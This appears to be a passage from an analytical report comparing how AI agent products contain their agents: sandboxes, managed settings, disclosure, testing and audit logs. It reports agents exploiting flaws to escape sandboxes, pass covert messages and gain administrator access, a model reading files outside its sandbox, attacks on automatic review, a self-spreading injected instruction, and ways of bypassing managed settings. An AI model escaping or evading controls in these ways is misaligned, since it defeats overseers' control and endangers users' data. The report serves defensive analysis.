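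As companies merge their products, more of these links fall within a single app. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, described ChatGPT Work as OpenAI's "long-awaited super app", and Anthropic is combining chat and Cowork on its individual plans. Asking which product is weakest makes little sense for a merged app, because a session's risk depends on everything it can reach, including tools that used to belong to a different product.

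### Which harms fit the claim

The claim that the weakest product sets the real risk is most accurate for a malicious user who wants harmful text. That user can choose any product, needs no access to files or accounts, and succeeds as soon as one product gives the answer. Only protections that come with the model, or that the developer applies to every product, can prevent this. This case is the best argument for giving every product the same minimum safeguards.

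It is also fairly accurate when an attacker targets one person or company and wants something that several of the victim's AI products can reach, such as a mailbox. The risk then depends on the weakest product the victim uses, which may not be the developer's weakest. Someone who has never installed Claude Code can't lose files through it, unless a colleague who uses it has access to the same shared drive.

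The claim that the weakest product sets the real risk is mostly wrong for careless use and ordinary model mistakes. In these cases nobody is seeking out the weakest product, and a fairly safe product with many users can do more total harm than a risky one with few. In the invented example, the API is only the third most dangerous product per session but accounts for more than a quarter of the expected harm.

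Catastrophic accidents follow the same pattern, even if a single one would outweigh everything else. When failures are rare, the chance of at least one catastrophe is roughly the sum of the chances across all sessions on all surfaces. In the example, 10 of the 20 failures happen in the browser. If every failure had the same small chance of becoming a catastrophe, making the browser perfectly safe would remove only half of the danger.

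## What consistent containment could mean

Containing a model consistently seems sensible because a malicious user can choose whichever product has the weakest safeguards. However, "consistent" can mean at least four things, and a developer could achieve any of them and still have unsafe products.

### Four meanings of consistency

Most simply, consistent containment could mean using the same sandbox mode, network rule and approval policy on every surface. An administrator can check this by comparing configuration files. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, Codex's command-line tool, editor extension and desktop app share configuration layers, so one file can cover all three.

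Suppose that file lets Codex write only in the folder where it starts. This is a reasonable limit for a programmer who keeps the folder in Git, which stores earlier versions. If the invoice owner's folder holds the only copies of forty invoices, the same setting lets one careless command delete them all. Settings can also differ without harm. The chat app's container needs no rule about the owner's saved passwords, because it can't reach the owner's disk.

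Identical settings aren't always possible. Willison asked Claude, running in a cloud session of Claude Code, to test a tool that starts small virtual machines. The session was already inside a virtual machine that couldn't start another, so Claude ran the tests on GitHub's servers instead. A company that required a separate virtual machine for all untrusted code couldn't apply that rule there, and an agent trying to comply might move the work somewhere with different limits.

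A containment floor is a minimum set of limits that holds on every surface, with stricter limits where needed. An administrator can test it by trying a forbidden action on each surface. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* gives an example for Codex that allows only reading on most computers but also allows writing on named development servers. The example forbids full access on all of them.

An agent can meet such a floor and still do harm. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes a gym-reservation agent whose limits specified which endpoint it could call but not whose reservation it could change. In CoSAI's terms, a sandbox controls whether an agent can reach a resource, and "bounded authority" controls what it may do there. Conversely, an app that only looks up the weather could fall short of the floor by having no sandbox, yet do little harm.

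Equal residual risk means that the expected harm remaining after all safeguards is the same for every product. One product could meet this standard with a strict sandbox and another with careful supervision. But a developer could also meet it by loosening the safeguards on its safest product until that product was as dangerous as its worst, even though nobody is harmed merely because chat is safer than the terminal.

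The result also depends on whether the developer equalises total expected harm or expected harm per session. In the invented example of four surfaces, the browser and the command line each produce 200 units of expected harm, but a browser session is twice as dangerous as a command-line session, so an attacker who could choose would still choose the browser. Measuring residual risk precisely enough to equalise it is harder still, because even the miss rate of Claude Code's automatic review is known only roughly.

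The fourth meaning is that the same rule has the same effect everywhere. This is probably what most administrators want, but many settings control a tool or the wording of a command instead of an outcome. Anthropic warns that blocking Claude Code's page-fetching tool doesn't stop shell commands from downloading pages with a program such as `curl`. A rule against `curl` still misses the same program called as `/usr/bin/curl`. A network allowlist enforced by the sandbox applies however Claude writes the command.

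A rule's effect can also depend on the operating system. Codex lets administrators forbid it from reading certain files, but on native Windows the rule applies only to Codex's own file tools, so a shell command could still read them.

A rule can have the same effect in every product and still leave a serious gap. If a firm blocks sending email everywhere but forgets to block deletion, a hijacked agent could still empty the mailbox. A rule can also affect products differently without causing harm. For example, one Claude Code setting disables all permission rules except the company's own. In local Cowork sessions, it also cancels the rules that let Claude write to the user's chosen folder, so Claude may be unable to save its work, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose anything.

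### The case for deliberate differences

Anthropic designs containment partly around who is supervising the agent, aiming to "match isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight." Programmers can usually read a shell command, so Claude Code launched without a sandbox but with approval prompts for writes, shell commands and network access. Cowork is for office workers, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that was "absolute and always-on" and gave it a virtual machine. In chat, users don't have to judge commands because the code never runs on their computers.

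Isolation has drawbacks that not every user should have to accept. A full virtual machine takes longer to start than an operating-system sandbox, and a temporary container gives Claude no lasting workspace. Anthropic considers it a failure to burden experts with too much friction or to trust non-experts too much. Stronger isolation can also replace supervision. For example, Anthropic provides a ready-made development container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, without a user approving each action.

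The principle is sound, but people who can read a command don't always read it carefully. Most of the professional testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. People also use products designed for someone else. A bookkeeper who moves from Cowork to Claude Code to keep tasks local, as Anthropic advises, could end up with containment meant for programmers. Matching isolation to the particular decision would be safer. A bookkeeper can check the recipient of an email, while a sandbox would limit commands that neither the bookkeeper nor a tired programmer is likely to check well.

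### The case for a common floor

Users often move between surfaces in the middle of a task. A programmer can start a Codex task on a laptop and hand it to the cloud along with any unfinished changes. The task then runs in a different sandbox with different network settings, though the programmer may still think of it as the same task. A minimum set of limits shared by every surface would keep the most important ones in place when the task moves.

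Administrators can make a similar mistake when one company's products have names that are alike. Anthropic lets administrators restrict which GitHub accounts its Claude GitHub App can link to, but members' cloud sessions use each member's own GitHub access. Anthropic therefore warns against relying on the restriction to control which code those sessions can reach.

A minimum standard for containment is most useful when it describes outcomes. The invoice owner's firm might require that code run by an agent can't read saved passwords or contact unlisted sites, and that commands don't run if their sandbox fails to start. Claude's chat container already comes close to meeting this standard on individual plans. On the command line, the firm would have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox, list the password files it should block, enforce a strict allowlist of sites and prevent the tool from starting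 without the sandbox. Connectors would need their own rules because they can send data by another route.

### Managed settings in Claude Code

Companies can enforce some of these limits through managed settings, which take precedence over a developer's own settings in Claude Code. An administrator can install them on each computer, through a file or device-management software, or deliver them from the claude.ai console. Their reach is narrower than the name suggests:

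| Where Claude runs | Settings installed on the device | Settings from the claude.ai console |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal, editor or desktop app | Apply | Apply with an eligible company login |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Don't apply | Apply |
| Claude Code through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Apply | Don't apply |
| Automated Claude Code job with a Console API key | Apply if installed on that machine | Don't apply |
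| Cowork on the user's computer | Apply by default | Don't apply |
| Cowork in the cloud or a full virtual machine | Don't apply | Don't apply |
| Chat, Claude in Chrome and other software using the API | Don't apply | Don't apply |

The gap for Cowork matters because most new tasks now run in the cloud. An administrator who sets strict rules for Claude Code in the console has to configure Cowork separately, even though Anthropic builds local Cowork sessions on Claude Code.

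Using both delivery methods can also weaken a policy. By default, Claude Code takes most settings only from the highest-ranking source, and the console outranks the device. Suppose a company has installed a rule on its computers that blocks Claude from reading a password file. If the company later uses the console only to set a default model, Claude Code stops applying the rule without warning, though its status page lists the skipped source. Administrators can make Claude Code combine the sources, and some settings, including several sandbox locks, apply from any source.

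Developers can't remove entries from a managed list, but they can add their own to some lists unless the administrator locks those lists. If a company approves three network destinations, a developer may therefore add a fourth.

On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only in WSL2, the Linux environment. By default, Claude Code in WSL2 doesn't read the company's Windows policy, so a user who switches to WSL2 for the sandbox could end up without the managed rules. An administrator can prevent this by extending the policy to WSL2.

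Console settings are also weak against a determined user. Anthropic calls them "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and says users can bypass them on an unmanaged device without administrator rights. For example, a user can set a variable that sends requests through another provider, which makes Claude Code skip fetching the settings.

Ordinary failures can also leave a session without the company's settings. On a first launch, a session may open before the settings arrive. If the fetch fails and the computer has no saved copy, Claude Code normally continues without them and warns interactive users. Companies can make it refuse to start instead, but then developers can't use it when the settings service is unreachable. Settings installed through device-management software are harder to bypass because the operating system can protect them from changes.

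### Codex's requirements file

Codex's equivalent is a requirements file that limits sandbox modes, approval policies, web search and other settings. If a user chooses a forbidden value, Codex switches to a permitted one and tells them. A company can install the file on its computers or deliver the rules from OpenAI's servers when users sign in with a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise account.

Codex combines these sources setting by setting. A rule on the device still applies if the cloud rules don't mention that setting, which avoids the problem with Claude Code's default. But if a user belongs to several groups with different cloud rules, Codex applies only the first matching set, though an administrator might expect all the groups' restrictions to apply.

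The file covers local Codex sessions in the command-line tool, app and editor extension. It doesn't set limits for ChatGPT's cloud browser or API applications, and Codex's cloud environments have their own internet settings. The local limits may therefore not apply when a programmer hands a task to the cloud.

OpenAI has described cloud delivery of the rules as "best-effort". If Codex couldn't fetch them and had no valid saved copy, it continued without them. OpenAI may have tightened this since, but a company that can't accept the risk should also install the rules file on its computers.

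### Shared sandboxes and shared failures

A company can also use the same sandbox for several agents. Anthropic's open-source runtime can wrap an agent, a connector or another program. Willison worked with Prime Radiant, an AI research lab, on a different approach, where agents send their code to a separate sandbox to run. Claude Code, Codex and Pi can all use it, so one network allowlist can cover code from all three.

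These tools restrict only the programs that someone runs through them. In Willison's design, the agent stays outside the sandbox. Neither tool limits what an agent does in a signed-in web page or through a connector on someone else's server. Anthropic's chat container uses a separate system. A shared sandbox therefore makes containment more consistent for code execution, but not for the agent's other actions.

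The main objection to shared components is that they fail together. Suppose four products each have a separately built sandbox with a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one product has a flaw is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. The chance that all four do is 0.05⁴, or about 0.0006%. If the products share one sandbox with the same 5% chance of a flaw, both chances are 5%. The expected number of flawed products is 0.2 either way.

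Sharing a sandbox therefore helps against an attacker who needs only one weak product and can choose which to attack. Sharing is worse if simultaneous failures would be far more damaging than isolated ones. A shared sandbox may also be better than each separate one because engineers can concentrate their testing on it and fix a flaw once. Separate sandboxes built by one company may also repeat the same mistake.

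Anthropic's experience supports sharing established isolation tools across products. Long-tested tools such as hypervisors and gVisor held up in its products, while the newer proxy it built for Cowork failed.

But mature software can also fail. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, an established commercial product for distributing software packages. Artifactory was the agents' only permitted route to the network, and they also used it as a shared message board. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

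A flaw in ChatGPT followed a similar pattern. ChatGPT shows interactive previews in a sandboxed part of the page, but a maths library in the main page accepted messages from the sandbox. Researchers at Parameter Labs used this connection and an approved YouTube address to run their own code in the main page. An attacker could then use a malicious link to steal a user's private data or act in their account. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

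These cases suggest that a component's age matters less than Anthropic's comparison implies. Cowork's proxy, Artifactory and the maths library all connected a sandbox to something outside it. Any component that does this needs especially close testing, whether the developer wrote it or bought it.

### Whether sandboxing can be enough

The OpenAI incident has divided people over how much to expect from sandboxes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community mostly treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan seek a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

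Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, puts more blame on OpenAI's engineering. In a comment that Willison quoted, he argues that an openly available model from 2025, with a harness built for hacking, could have escaped in the same way and broken into most networks. On this view, the incident is better evidence of flaws in OpenAI's sandbox than of the limits of sandboxing.

Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer who sets out to referee the arguments, partly supports this view. An internal OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May but did not act. When heavy traffic crashed Artifactory in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the machine without fixing a known flaw in its Linux kernel. By 19 July, the agents had administrator access to a research cluster. Prompt investigation and routine patching might have stopped them much earlier.

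But better maintenance wouldn't have removed flaws that nobody knew about, including the ones the agents first used in Artifactory. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber defeated virtual machines. The tester had suspected it would succeed, and seeing how often and how it did so removed any doubt. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because such a machine has too many features to attack, and even a display adds a possible way out.

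This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's confidence in hypervisors, but the two rest on different evidence. Anthropic was describing its products up to May 2026, and most agents inside them probably had no reason to attack the virtual machine. Trail of Bits tested whether a capable agent could break out. Its result is the better guide to a model trying to escape, though a stripped-down virtual machine might be harder to escape than an ordinary one.

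Imperfect sandboxes may still be the best available protection for ordinary work. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's automatic review that worked about 80% of the time. In some runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the automatic review blocked Claude's command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, keeping credentials away from them and monitoring them. Willison agrees that a sandbox is necessary when there is any risk of attack.

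Green also describes a danger that doesn't depend on an agent breaking out of containment. OpenAI's agents left instructions for one another in the shared package store, and these changed what other agents did. Green argues that email, Slack or shared documents could carry instructions between people's personal agents in the same way, allowing a malicious one to spread like a computer worm. Researchers have shown that models can pass on self-replicating instructions, but Green knew of no such worm in the wild.

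Even perfect sandboxes would not stop a worm of this kind, because an agent can spread it while obeying every limit on its files and network access. For example, the invoice owner's agent could copy a hidden instruction into the summary it emails to the bookkeeper, and the bookkeeper's agent could forward it.

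## What developers publish about containment

A firm that wants the same minimum limits in every product first has to find out what each product does by default. Some developers publish this in detail, though often on pages that cover only one product. Many publish very little.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys what developers had made public about 30 agents by the end of 2025. The agents were 12 chat products (including Claude Code), five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, eight of them about safety. They relied on documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations, and ran no experiments. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

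The AI Agent Index reports documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for nine agents, mostly command-line tools and browser agents. These agents may come from fewer than nine companies, because the Index lists products separately. It has five entries for OpenAI, three for Google and two for Anthropic.

Across all the agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields had no public information. The share was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. A gap doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, and the index uses different labels for "we found nothing" and "the developer has none". Some gaps may matter less than others. HubSpot's agents, for example, mainly work with a company's internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox, though a hijacked agent could still do a lot of damage in a customer database.

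A documented sandbox may also be off by default, as it is in Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The figure of nine is therefore a poor guide to how many agents run in a sandbox.

The index included only agents that people can use without software engineering skills, so it excluded bare APIs, where customers have to build most of the containment themselves.

Most published safety evaluations covered the model, not the agent. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of their case studies counts only two, omitting Codex and Claude Code, perhaps because it includes only cards devoted entirely to an agent. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 agents had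 frontier levels of autonomy, but only the same four of them had published safety evaluations of the agent. Since a model can behave very differently in another harness, buyers of the other nine had little evidence about the product itself.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) seems to be the latest edition. The index's website still showed the 2025 edition in June 2026, and the version published in the proceedings of a computing conference covers the same 30 agents. The index therefore predates the year's product changes, and one of its five browser agents, ChatGPT Atlas, no longer exists.

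### Comparisons, manuals and labels

Anthropic's May 2026 account compares claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork and describes how some of their limits failed. It explains well why the products differ but is less useful for configuring them. Its summary table covers the overhead of isolation, how much the user has to understand and the blast radius, but has no column for network access and leaves out Claude in Chrome and the API.

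The table lists Claude Code's blast radius as "Local workspace". That is roughly right for writing files when the sandbox is on, but it is wrong for the default setting, which leaves the sandbox off. An administrator who relied on the table alone would underestimate the risk.

OpenAI's Codex documentation states the defaults exactly and includes a table showing the effect of each common combination of sandbox mode and approval policy. Users can test the sandbox themselves with the `codex sandbox` command, which runs a program of their choice inside it and, on a Mac, can log what the sandbox blocked. But the documentation covers only Codex, so a firm that also uses ChatGPT's cloud browser has to make its own comparison of the two.

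OpenAI also uses a much shorter disclosure that covers several products. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for certain features of ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. When a programmer gives Codex internet access, the settings screen shows the label and explains what will change, what the risks are and when the access is appropriate. The Codex documentation also puts the label beside the mode that removes the sandbox and approvals.

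People see the label as they make the choice, when few of them would open a manual. However, it has only one level for all network access, so a task that can contact one approved site seems to carry the same label as a task that can contact any site. OpenAI says it will remove a label when security advances have sufficiently reduced the risk for general use, but doesn't say how it will decide this. Users therefore can't tell whether an unlabelled feature has become safer or never had a label.

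OpenAI grades risks more finely for Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that disables or limits features an attacker could use to get data out, such as live web access. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI rates reading from a trusted app as medium risk, and changing something in one as high risk if people outside the trusted group might see the result. If the invoice owner's bookkeeper works for another firm, emailing them the summary would probably count as high risk. Separate ratings for each action are more useful to the owner than one label for the whole Gmail connector.

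Readers have to combine a sandboxing guide, a configuration reference and a list of settings, all on separate pages of Google's documentation, to work out whether Gemini CLI's sandbox is on and what it restricts. But Google publishes the tool's source code, as OpenAI does for Codex, so programmers can check the documentation against it.

Parker's December 2025 post explains in detail the reasoning behind the limits on Gemini in Chrome. Google had built only part of the design by then, so readers can't tell from the post which parts are now in use.

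### What system cards name

To apply a result from a system card to a product, a reader needs to know which surface and harness the developer tested and which safeguards were on. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives some of this information:

| Test | Product or harness | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests about elections | API and claude.ai | System prompt on claude.ai only |
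| Malicious use of a coding agent | Claude Code's tools and system prompt | Extra production safeguards off |
| Malicious computer use | No product named | Extra production safeguards off |
| Prompt injection in coding and computer use | No product named | Blocking classifiers on; results with and without injection probes |
| Prompt injection in the browser | Cowork's harness | Results with auto mode and without injection probes |
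| Alignment | Various harnesses, mostly not a specific product | Classifiers on in some tests |

The probes are automated checks that look for injected instructions in a tool's results before the model acts on them.

In the card's section on robustness "across different surfaces", "surfaces" means kinds of task, such as coding and browser use, not products. A coding result could be relevant to Claude Code in a terminal, a cloud session or an API application, which all have different limits.

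The prompt-injection results also leave out containment. They measure how often an attack succeeded against the agent, but not which files and sites the agent could reach in a real product, so they are evidence of how likely a failure is, not how much damage it could do. Even the description of the browser test, which names Cowork's harness, doesn't specify whether the sessions ran locally or in the cloud.

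Anthropic also acknowledges that the browser test's configuration without injection probes doesn't exist in Cowork, which always runs them. Results from that configuration are useful for comparing models, but the results with auto mode on are more relevant to Cowork users. The September card for Opus 5.5 has a similar limitation, because Anthropic tested the model's behaviour in Claude Code and computer use without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

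Test results listed under one model's name can come mostly from another model. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer instead. In one coding test listed under Fable 5.1, 95% of the valid responses came from Opus 4.8. The attacks in the test succeeded 9.26% of the time overall, but never on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Including the substituted responses makes sense because users encounter the same substitution. But someone whose work rarely triggers the classifier would mostly be using Fable 5.1, which gave few of the responses in the test.

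The card's closest comparison between two products is its election test, which gives five rows of results for recent models on the API without a system prompt and, where available, on claude.ai. The differences are small and the margins of error overlap. The test measures the effect of instructions, so a sandbox or network rule would not have changed the answers.

OpenAI also varies in how clearly it identifies the setup behind a result. It notes that its results on GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills reflect a special form of access and "not the default production configuration", a warning against applying them directly to ordinary customers. In its safety overview for the same model, it reports fewer destructive actions in "realistic browsing and professional computer environments", which could describe several of its products.

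Leaving out the product surface can also make a capability test hard to interpret. Mowshowitz quotes a passage about biological risk trials from Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The teams in the trials had serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model. The quoted passage doesn't name the products. If those products limited the teams, the same model might be more capable in a better harness.

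### How documents go out of date

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Cowork "runs on a user's desktop". According to a later Anthropic support page, sessions now run in the cloud by default. A firm that approved Cowork in May because its files would stay on staff computers would have to reconsider the approval.

Some of the old advice is still right, but for a different reason. In May, a company's security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork because of the virtual machine. It can't monitor activity inside a cloud session either, because the session doesn't run on the company's computers.

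The May account is also inconsistent about the original design. According to its text, Anthropic had moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, but its summary table still lists Cowork as a "Sealed VM". Someone who read only the table would think the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine.

The support page is newer but undated. It mentions 6 October 2026, so Anthropic must have revised it around then or later, but it has no changelog showing when each default changed. Parts of it may soon need another revision, because it describes the merger of chat and Cowork as still in progress.

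Test results go out of date too. In July, Opus 5's figure on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts. The Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8% for the same model. In between, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the tests began to include substitute models, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Opus 5 became less safe.

Gray Swan also found that some runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used extended reasoning, because a default in Anthropic's API had changed. Professional testers missed this change, so a small firm's administrator could easily miss a similar one.

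### A containment table

None of these documents puts all the important limits in one place. A developer could list them in a table with one row for each way of running a product. Nine columns would cover most of what an administrator needs. This format is a suggestion, not an industry standard.

Turned on its side, with two rows filled in from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation, the table would look like this:

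| | Codex CLI | Claude Cowork, cloud session on an Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Code location | The user's computer, in an operating-system sandbox | A temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Files in reach | Can read most of the disk; can write to the working folder and temporary folders | The session's own files; folders the user has connected, while the desktop app is online |
| Network default | Off | Off |
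| Traffic exempt from the network rule | Web search (cached by default); connector calls | Web search and fetching; connector calls; Claude in Chrome |
| Credentials | Any saved in files that commands can read | Session tokens that expire within hours; connector tokens stay outside the sandbox |
| Approver | The user, unless Auto-review is on | Default not stated; administrators can require fresh approval for each restricted tool call |
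| If the sandbox fails | Not stated, apart from advice for Docker | Not stated for cloud sessions |
| Logs | Export off by default | Available through Anthropic's Compliance API; optional monitoring export |
| Date checked | 26 May 2026 | Undated page, October 2026 or later |

The column for exempt traffic is there because "off" alone would be misleading for both products.

Neither page clearly explains what happens if the sandbox fails in these two set-ups, so an administrator can't be sure that commands would stop. Explicitly marking this as "not stated" is useful because it gives the administrator a question to ask the developer.

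Listing the network default and the logs together also makes it easier to see where they conflict. Codex's exported logs can include the sandbox settings, approval decisions and tool results, but a company has to turn the export on. Even then, if the command-line tool has no network access, the logs can't reach the company's collection server, so the company has to allow that server's address to get a central record.

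Some products need several rows. Claude Code would need at least one with the sandbox off, one with it on and one for cloud sessions. Cowork would need a second row for the companies that still run it locally. A firm would also need to keep its own version of the table, because adding one connector or approving one more site can make the developer's defaults irrelevant.

### What to publish and what to withhold

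A public table would help attackers a little. Someone who knows which sites an allowlist permits can look for one that accepts uploads, as in the attack that sent Cowork users' files through Anthropic's own API. OpenAI publishes the default policy that Codex's automatic reviewer follows, so an attacker can tailor a malicious request to it.

Anthropic argues that its prompt-injection tests are harder than real attacks partly because a real attacker doesn't know the target deployment. If so, secrecy offers some protection, but anyone can install Codex or subscribe to Claude and find out what the defaults allow. Hiding the defaults would mostly inconvenience customers, who have less reason than an attacker to spend days experimenting. An outsider can't easily discover how a particular company has set up its agents, including its connectors and any sites it has added to the allowlist. The company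 can keep that private even if the developer publishes every default.

Reports from outsiders have already helped fix containment failures, including the Cowork upload route and the Claude Code flaws that let code run before the user agreed to anything. Anthropic also published its sandbox runtime's code so that others could audit it. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting vulnerabilities. The developers of the other 12 may be missing useful reports.

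The case for secrecy is much stronger for a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. A developer can fix it first and publish the details later. The same applies to flaws that AI models find in other companies' software. When OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's hacking results, it was still reporting two vulnerabilities to the affected software's maintainers.

Developers also withhold information for reasons other than keeping it from attackers. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had caught the model reading files outside its sandbox. Anthropic left out two related observations because describing them required a third party's approval. It considered both less concerning than the published case, but readers can't check that judgement.

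Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers sandboxing inside the company among other subjects, is public in redacted form and includes a section on the scope of the redactions, so readers know that something is missing. A containment table could do the same by marking an entry "withheld" and giving the reason, so that readers don't assume an undisclosed safeguard doesn't exist.

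## How containment is tested and audited

A containment table records what a developer or administrator believes a product's limits are. That belief can be wrong, as it was in Anthropic's testing incidents. Checks on those limits range from a user trying one forbidden command to an outside organisation reading a developer's internal records.

### Trying forbidden actions

The `codex sandbox` command lets users test Codex's sandbox without a model. It has versions for macOS, Linux and Windows, and users can choose which set of permissions to apply. The invoice owner could use it to check whether commands can read the file that contains the forgotten mail password, which they can by default.

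Leaving the model out of a containment test makes the result easier to interpret. If someone asks an agent to upload a password file and no upload happens, that is evidence of containment only if the sandbox blocked the connection. The model may instead have refused, or an automatic reviewer may have denied the request.

Reading the source code can reveal mistakes that a tester might not think to look for. Anthropic gives the example of symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. If a program checks that a path is inside the permitted folder before it follows any links, a link placed in that folder can lead the agent outside it. A reviewer can see the order of those steps in the code without having to think of planting a link.

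Anyone can read the code of Codex, Gemini CLI and Anthropic's sandbox runtime. But a well-written sandbox doesn't help someone who never turns it on. Reviews also go out of date. Willison's 2025 analysis of Codex's sandbox, for example, describes a Linux mechanism that Codex no longer uses by default. For a cloud product such as claude.ai, much of the containment depends on how Anthropic has configured its servers, which outsiders can't inspect.

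### One test for every surface

A company could test containment by having the agent attempt the same few forbidden actions on every surface its staff use. It would need three decoys: a fake password file outside the working folder, a web server that the company owns but hasn't put on any allowlist, and a test mailbox. The server's records would show whether a request arrived, so the tester wouldn't have to trust the agent's report.

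The model may be able to perform each action in several ways. In Claude Code, the tester should try to open the decoy file with both a shell command and the built-in Read tool, because the sandbox covers only shell commands. To contact the server, the tester should try a script, the page-fetching tool and any connector that accepts web addresses. The tester should also pair every forbidden attempt with a permitted one, such as opening an ordinary file in the working folder. If the permitted attempt also fails, the tool may be broken, so the test doesn't show that containment blocked the forbidden one.

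Going by the documented defaults, the results should look roughly like this:

| Surface | Read the decoy file | Contact the unlisted server | Send from the test mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, Enterprise plan | Out of reach | Scripts blocked; page fetching limited to search results and addresses the user shared | Possible if Gmail is connected |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Succeeds | Scripts need approval; page fetching follows separate rules | Possible through a connector |
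| Codex CLI | Succeeds | Scripts need approval | Possible through a connector |
| Claude in Chrome, automatic mode | No shell to read it with | Succeeds unless the automated check blocks it | Succeeds unless the automated check blocks it |

For each attempt, the tester would record any difference from the expected result, the layer that stopped the attempt, the product's version and whether the company's logs captured the attempt.

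A sandbox rule should produce the same result every time, so one attempt per route is usually enough. An automatic reviewer is less predictable. If it misses 5% of dangerous actions, 20 independent attempts have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of showing no failure. The tester would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Repeating the test after each release would catch many changes. But developers can also change a cloud product without the customer installing anything, so the company should run the test on a schedule too.

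### Developers' own tests

A fixed list of forbidden actions can't reveal an escape route nobody has thought of. Anthropic therefore asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to first have the model attack its own sandbox. The model looks for weaknesses in the configuration, then tries to escape, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, it has no internet connection and, ideally, a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic recommends doing this at length before the first evaluation run, because an evaluation may run thousands of times.

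Anthropic also gives its own unreleased models the task of escaping its virtual machines. In August 2026, it reported that it had searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. Where the evaluations had used Anthropic's sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach something outside. It did find that models had used several misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise beyond the sandbox. Routine tests should therefore check how a sandbox is configured as well as whether a model can break out of it.

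Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward, although it monitored some high-risk evaluations live. These checks cover Anthropic's training and testing environments, so they might not detect a wrong network setting in the chat app.

### What company security software can see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers. It monitors programs, files and network connections, and alerts the security team to anything suspicious.

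This software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine or its cloud sessions. Anthropic partly addressed the virtual machine gap by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Moving the agent loop onto the host should have made the agent's file reads and page fetches visible in local sessions, but Anthropic confirms that activity inside the virtual machine, where shell commands run, remains hidden.

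Claude Code and Codex run local commands as ordinary processes on the user's computer, where security software can normally monitor them. A company that rejected Cowork for its poor visibility and chose Claude Code with the sandbox off could monitor the agent more closely, but would lose the barrier between the agent and the computer.

Even when security software detects an action, it can't show why the agent took it. OpenAI combines endpoint alerts with Codex's logs. An alert might show that a process started or a file changed, and the logs show the user's request, the approvals and any network rule that applied. An AI agent compares the two and passes its analysis to the security team. In the invoice example, an endpoint alert might show a connection to a mail server, but investigators would need the agent's log to find out whether the owner had asked for an email.

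### Which products the audit logs cover

Anthropic and OpenAI both let business customers export records through what each calls a Compliance API. Coverage depends on where a session runs and how the user signed in. The table combines details from Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* and OpenAI's *Governance and Observability*, among other pages:

| Product | Are prompts and replies in the exports? |
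|---|---|
| Claude chat, Enterprise plan | Yes |
| Cowork, on the computer or in the cloud | Yes |
| Claude Code on the user's computer, with an Enterprise login | Yes |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | No |
| Claude Code with a Console API key, or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes, in beta |
| Applications built on Claude's API | No, only administrative events |
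| ChatGPT chat, Enterprise and Edu plans | Yes |
| Codex, signed in through ChatGPT | Yes |
| Codex with an API key | No |
| Applications built on OpenAI's API | No |

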